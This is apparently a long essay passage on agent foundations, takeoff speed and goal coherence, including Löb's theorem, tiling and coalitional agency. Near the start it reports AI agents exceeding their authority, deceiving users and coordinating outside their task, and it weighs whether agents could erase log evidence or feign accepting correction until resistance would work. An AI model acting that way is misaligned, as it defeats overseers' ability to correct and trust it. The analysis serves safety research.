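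Working around an obstacle takes some persistence, so these agents were doing more than drifting. The simpler explanation is that they kept going with what they took to be their assignment, not that they wanted influence or resources, since a false tip about a murder would do little to gain either. Companies select for that persistence because customers pay for it, and in these cases it was stronger than the agents' respect for limits.

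METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects further cases. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. An agent with a secret long-term goal would have good reason to erase that evidence. The fact that none succeeded counts slightly against such goals, but the agents may have lacked the skill, and a successful cover-up would not appear in the collection.

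METR selected these incidents. Eighteen came from its own evaluations, where it also found many other cheating attempts that it left out. The collection shows what kinds of behaviour occur, but it cannot show how often they occur or whether they are becoming more common, because it does not count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### A shared goal among short-lived agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated outside their assigned task, and no single agent had to hold a goal for long. A group can keep a goal in its shared records after any one member has finished, much as a company can complete a project after everyone who started it has left.

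A group may even hold a goal more reliably than its members. Suppose an agent works for two hours and leaves notes for a successor, which understands the goal correctly 95 per cent of the time. The original goal has about a 54 per cent chance of surviving 12 such handovers. If three agents read the notes each time and the majority reading is used, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. This assumes the agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model would probably misread the same sentence in the same way, so the real benefit would be smaller.

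Tests of single agents would miss this kind of coherence. A researcher who examined one member of such a group might find that it kept no memories or plans from one day to the next, and conclude that nothing in the system had a lasting goal. The July incident shows that copies of an agent can act as a unit, at least briefly, even if they have not shown lasting goals individually. This is evidence for Veedrac's worry that a swarm of limited programs could organize itself around one aim.

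This evidence also comes from one episode. The agents came from the same company and had similar assignments, so they needed little persuasion to work together. Agents that served competing clients would have less in common. The incident does not show that the group's goal would have lasted beyond the work that brought the agents together.

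## What each combination would mean for theories of ideal agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared a goal for a while, but they were nothing like AIXI. AI safety researchers have long argued about whether the mathematics of ideal agents is much use for understanding the systems people build. Takeoff speed and the onset of coherence matter to this debate because they determine what kind of system is decisive and how long researchers have to prepare for it.

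### How much the limit of intelligence can teach

In a 2018 essay, Richard Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists have a short equation for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, and that many people in AI safety think about it as if it were momentum.

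By 2020, Ngo thought the real disagreement was about how much we can learn about the AI systems we worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Limiting cases can be useful, as they were when Einstein thought about very high speeds. But Ngo was unsure whether anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived for an arbitrarily long time. Ngo also doubted that "perfect fitness" makes sense, and perfect rationality may not make sense either.

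Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that rationality is probably more like fitness, but that biologists still needed a theory of evolution. In Demski's view, the field inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and has been trying to adapt it to agents that have limited computing power and are part of the physical world. That work can be useful even if no perfectly rational agent could exist.

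Demski's main example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. A textbook Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would already know the billionth digit of pi. No real reasoner can do this. Demski and Garrabrant explain that logical induction has a weaker requirement, roughly that nobody should be able to win money from the reasoner with bets that rely only on quick calculations. The method still needs enormous computing power. Ngo answered that if the ideal makes no sense, making it more realistic won't help much.

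Rohin Shah pointed out that the theory would have to meet further conditions to be worth pursuing. Researchers must be able to learn more about ideal agents, this knowledge must help people build AI they understand better, and it must arrive in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first condition, partly accepted the second and doubted the third.

Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be useful because it would probably be imprecise. Engineers can build a search engine out of logic gates, through many layers of design, because each layer behaves almost exactly as expected. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to it, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. Shah thought too many layers separated a theory of rationality from a working AI system. Demski replied that a good security argument needs only a few assumptions,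 as long as each is very likely to be true. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. An assumption such as "the agent has one fixed set of goals" might be nearly true of the decisive systems in one kind of takeoff and plainly false in another.

### Fast takeoff with early coherence

In this combination, the decisive system is a single agent, or a unified set of copies, that designs its own successors within months. Idealized agent theory fits this case better than it fits the others, because the agent is close to what Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to produce. The fit could still be poor if growth stops well short of perfect rationality, as Ord warns it might.

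This takeoff also leaves the least time to develop the theory and the fewest systems to test it on. Shah granted that learning from experiments would look like a worse strategy if people had to get everything right before a sudden jump in capability, because they could gather less evidence. Shah was still not convinced that theory was the right alternative.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends working without experiments. Powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to study it would be too dangerous, and Altair thinks existing models do not show the phenomenon the theory is about. Altair takes encouragement from nuclear physics, where researchers got reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

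A critical reply to the essay objects that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that experiments on models are cheap. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. Another commenter answered that information theory and Turing's account of computation came from thinking, not experiments, though the critic had already suggested that computation might be unusually easy to formalize. The nuclear example supports the critic more than Altair, since physicists had measured how real nuclei behave before they built a reactor. The theory would be most relevant in a fast takeoff with early coherence, but it would also be least likely to have passed any comparable test in that case.

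### Fast takeoff with late coherence

If capability grows quickly while coherence lags, the decisive systems are swarms of short-lived agents or collections of AI services like those Drexler proposed. A theory of one ideal agent doesn't describe them. We might conclude that the theory doesn't apply during the decisive period, or instead that it will matter soon afterwards because incoherent systems will build coherent successors.

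The theory doesn't cover the decisive period if coherence never arrives or arrives after the outcome is settled. For example, the swarms might cause a catastrophe or help governments set strict limits on what anyone can build. But if Drexler is right that somebody will probably build a self-modifying agent, designing that agent may be the most important thing the incoherent systems do. The theory would then describe the agent, though not the systems that designed it.

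People would need the theory before the handover, when no existing system would fit it. In a fast takeoff, they might have only a few months. The most relevant part of the theory would be the successor problem, which is how an agent can trust a more capable agent that it creates.

### Trusting a more capable successor

The agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will learn things the agent doesn't know and face situations the agent can't understand. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent has the same problem with its own future self, which is another part of the world it has to predict.

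The agent cannot check all of its successor's decisions in advance. Anyone who could predict each of AlphaZero's moves could play as well as AlphaZero does. The agent therefore needs a reason to trust its successor's choices without knowing what they will be. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

Early work looked for that reason in logic. Suppose an AI runs a nuclear power station and acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that works the same way. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that to do so, the AI must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. If both use the same axioms, the AI is affirming that everything it can prove is true.

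A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows why this fails. Let P be any claim, even a false one such as "the reactor is safe without cooling". The AI can construct a sentence S that means "if S can be proved, then P is true". If the AI had a proof of S, it could also prove that S can be proved, and together these would give it a proof of P. Since the AI accepts that whatever it can prove is true, P would be true. The AI has therefore shown that if S can be proved, P is true. This is what S means, so the AI has proved S. Since S can be proved, P follows. An AI that trusts all its own proofs can therefore prove any claim.

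The problem also arises when agents reason about themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two replacements. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes a simpler way to avoid the problem by forbidding the second agent to act and using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. Such an assistant would be much like one of Drexler's services.

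An agent that trusts its successor without any reason can put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button at some point. Each day it trusts its future self to press the button later, so it never presses it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses probabilities instead of proofs, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, even if it could. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties never want to change them in their later selves.

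Ordinary expected utility maximizers can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying just loses 10 dollars, so an agent that goes by what it now knows will refuse. If it foresees this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An agent that uses updateless decision theory does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

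Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses all its responses in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that outcomes depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later self. A more realistic agent would make each decision separately. Their first proof for that case assumes that the agent's decisions never interfere with each other, which is close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper as an incremental improvement. The second paper drops the special category of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

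This work does not yet cover a handover from a builder without coherent goals to a coherent successor. Tiling theorems address whether an agent will preserve a property it already has. A swarm of services, or a laboratory where people and AI tools work together, may have no single set of goals to preserve. Demski's current project comes closer to that case. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, the project models human science as one bounded reasoner and AI progress as another to study when the first should trust the second.

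*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumptions about the builder's goals. It treats each version of an AI as a computer program and asks whether an automatic check can decide which updates to accept. It proves that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself and is written to perform badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Making the check random does not help.

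Most software updates don't contain a copy of the test they have to pass, so a check could still work well in practice. A cautious laboratory could also reject some good updates to avoid accepting bad ones. Moser and colleagues show that a laboratory can search reliably for improvements if it limits the length of each test and the number of proposed updates, but the guarantees cover only the test score. They construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. For example, each version of an agent might do better than the last during a one-hour test but worse after that.

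The successor problem gives some reason to think the theory matters even if the decisive systems are incoherent. However, the existing results cover simplified agents, and a laboratory could not determine from them which successor to build.

### Finishing the theory in time

Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. Few people are working on them. In 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so, and thought this was partly because people expected powerful AI soon (*Seeking Collaborators*). In 2026, Demski had many ideas for the next theorem but found it difficult to narrow them down to an achievable step (*coherent care*).

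AI could speed this up. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians using AI to discover and prove new results. Research on ideal agents was slower to benefit. In March 2026, a contributor to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* wrote that, apart from coding simple experiments, AI was "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". But by October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) credited AI with substantial help in developing its mathematics.

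A faster takeoff would require much more of this help. Suppose the theory needs another 30 years of work at the current pace. Theorists would have to work three times as fast on average if AI becomes decisive in ten years, and 30 times as fast if it becomes decisive in one.

AI that can automate its own development might prove theorems just as fast, because a computer can check each proof, but it can't check whether a definition of trust captures what people care about. Demski says new tiling theorems require new ideas, which take philosophical skill to find. AI may help least here, since METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

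If coherence came late, AI's help with a theory of ideal agents would be easier to accept, because tools with no lasting goals could do much of the work before any coherent agent existed. If coherence came early, the systems helping with the theory might have goals that the theory was meant to restrain. People could still check the proofs, but they would have less reason to trust the systems' advice about definitions.

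### Slow takeoff with early coherence

In this case, the decisive systems are the descendants of agents that held steady goals while they were still weak. Researchers would have agents to test the theory on and time to do it. They could let the agents edit their own instructions and see whether the agents protected their goals. They could also give the agents the coin-toss problem and see whether the agents wanted to rewrite themselves. Researchers would discover wrong predictions years before anyone's safety depended on them, and Altair's main reason for not doing experiments would no longer apply.

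The same experiments might make the theory less necessary. Shah compared the theory to a study of what makes animals fit, which is fascinating but less useful for learning how antidepressants work than observing what happens when an animal takes one. Similarly, if researchers could watch weak agents hand over to slightly stronger ones a thousand times, they might learn how to keep goals stable without proving theorems.

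According to MATS's summary, Demski answers that intelligent agents can break patterns that otherwise seem reliable, often deliberately. For example, an agent might accept correction a thousand times because resisting would have failed. It could start resisting as soon as that would work, and watching it longer beforehand would give no warning. A theory could help researchers tell which patterns depend on an agent's weakness. That is a good reason to keep working on theory even when evidence is plentiful, but the theory might not need to describe perfect rationality.

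A theory of ideal agents is most likely to be correct in a slow takeoff with early coherence. But it would probably matter less there than an equally good theory would in a fast takeoff, because people would have other ways to learn the same things.

### Whether less dangerous AI can end the danger

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that strongly pursues outcomes would be very dangerous, but disagreed about how much other factors would shape the period before such AI arrived. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the theory of ideal agents began, suggested that the crux might be whether "non-scary cognition" could end the acute risk period, when someone could still build an AI that causes a catastrophe. Soares added that the crux might instead be whether there would be a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition" that researchers could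 study, so that they could readily align the dangerous kind when it came.

A fast takeoff with late coherence might leave only months to study less dangerous systems, but those systems would be extremely capable. They might be able to secure the world's computers or help governments enforce a ban on more dangerous AI. A slow takeoff with late coherence would leave years for study, but the systems might be too weak to end the risk until late in that period.

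If less dangerous AI can end the acute risk period, people can finish the theory of ideal agents at leisure. If it can't, but people have a long time to study less dangerous AI, experiments may be enough, provided their lessons carry over to the dangerous kind. If neither is true, the remaining options are to rely on theory or to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The case for the theory is therefore strongest in this last case, which is also when people would have the least time to develop it.

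A slow takeoff with early coherence is hard to fit into this scheme because a weak agent with a lasting goal may already think in the dangerous way but lack the ability to do much harm. The period Soares had in mind would end early if "scary" describes how an AI thinks, but it could last for years if the word describes what an AI can do.

It is also unclear whether an AI could end the risk without becoming dangerous itself. Enforcing a worldwide ban takes years of steady work, and a system that could do it alone might need the kind of persistence that people fear. Governments could instead sustain the effort themselves and use AI services for separate parts of it. That might work if they kept control of the overall plan, which Drexler expects leaders to want.

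### Slow takeoff with late coherence, and agents made of parts

In the last combination, the decisive systems are muddled models and the organizations that use them. Researchers would have plenty of time to study these systems and plenty of them to test, but a theory of one ideal agent would describe them poorly. A theory of agents made of parts might describe them better, and it could also apply to the swarms in a fast takeoff.

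*Hierarchical Agency* argues that there is still no good mathematics for agents made of other agents. It calls for a theory in which the group and its members are the same kind of object, so that one set of rules could cover a company, a team inside it and a person on the team. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

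The standard way to merge agents in expected utility theory is to maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo argues that this is too inflexible. Suppose two services share 10 hours of computing time, and each service's utility is the number of hours it receives. If the first service has a weight of 0.6 and receives h hours, the average is 0.6h + 0.4(10 − h) = 4 + 0.2h, so the merged agent gives the first service all 10 hours. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer a fair one. Ngo proposes that the parts should instead agree on a procedure for making decisions, such as letting one divide the resource and the other choose a share.

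Such a coalition might not last. A critic objected that its members could pick a leader at random, after which the coalition would act like an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Ngo replied that this would leave the members much worse off than they could be, and compared it to a country that falls into dictatorship and is then overtaken by countries that did not. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that AIs may resist becoming single-minded because they want to protect the goals they already have. If coalitions tend to collapse, a theory of parts would describe only the period before a unified agent emerged.

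Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out when combining parts benefits all of them. They represent each part as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and define an outcome's utility to a part as the logarithm of the probability that part assigns to it. To combine two parts with equal weight, they multiply the parts' probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

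Suppose two parts of an agent each give a probability of 70 per cent to the same compromise, 29.99 per cent to their own outcome and 0.01 per cent to the other part's outcome. The combined agent gives the compromise a probability of about 98 per cent, because each part almost vetoes the other's outcome. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.61 to −0.43. Simply averaging the probabilities would lower it to −1.81, because each part would face a 15 per cent chance of an outcome it strongly opposes. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make one part better off without making another worse off. When there are only two parts and two possible outcomes, their own method can't either.

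The theory also predicts that bringing out a benevolent character in existing language models should bring out a hostile counterpart. Developers should then reduce misbehaviour more by drawing out the hostile character and suppressing it than by reinforcing the benevolent one alone. Researchers can test both predictions now, without waiting for a coherent agent.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a model's preferences from the probabilities it assigns. Predicting a war after a border incident does not make a language model want one. Lee and colleagues justify the inference by pointing out that training rewards models for giving high probability to the text they are learning from. That is true of the first stage of training, but not of reinforcement learning.

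An agent's parts can also be stages of its life. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* treats an agent's present and future selves as players in a game who can settle into a pattern that is bad for them. This could model an agent that undermines its own work during a long task, although the agent need not be an AI.

Theories of bargaining between parts may also leave out the pressures that hold the parts together. One commenter on Ngo's work suggests that agents plan ahead for about as long as selection would take to replace them. For instance, a company can make a ten-year investment if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. If this is true of AI, how far ahead agents plan will depend partly on how long customers keep them before switching to something better, and a slow takeoff would give researchers time to measure that.
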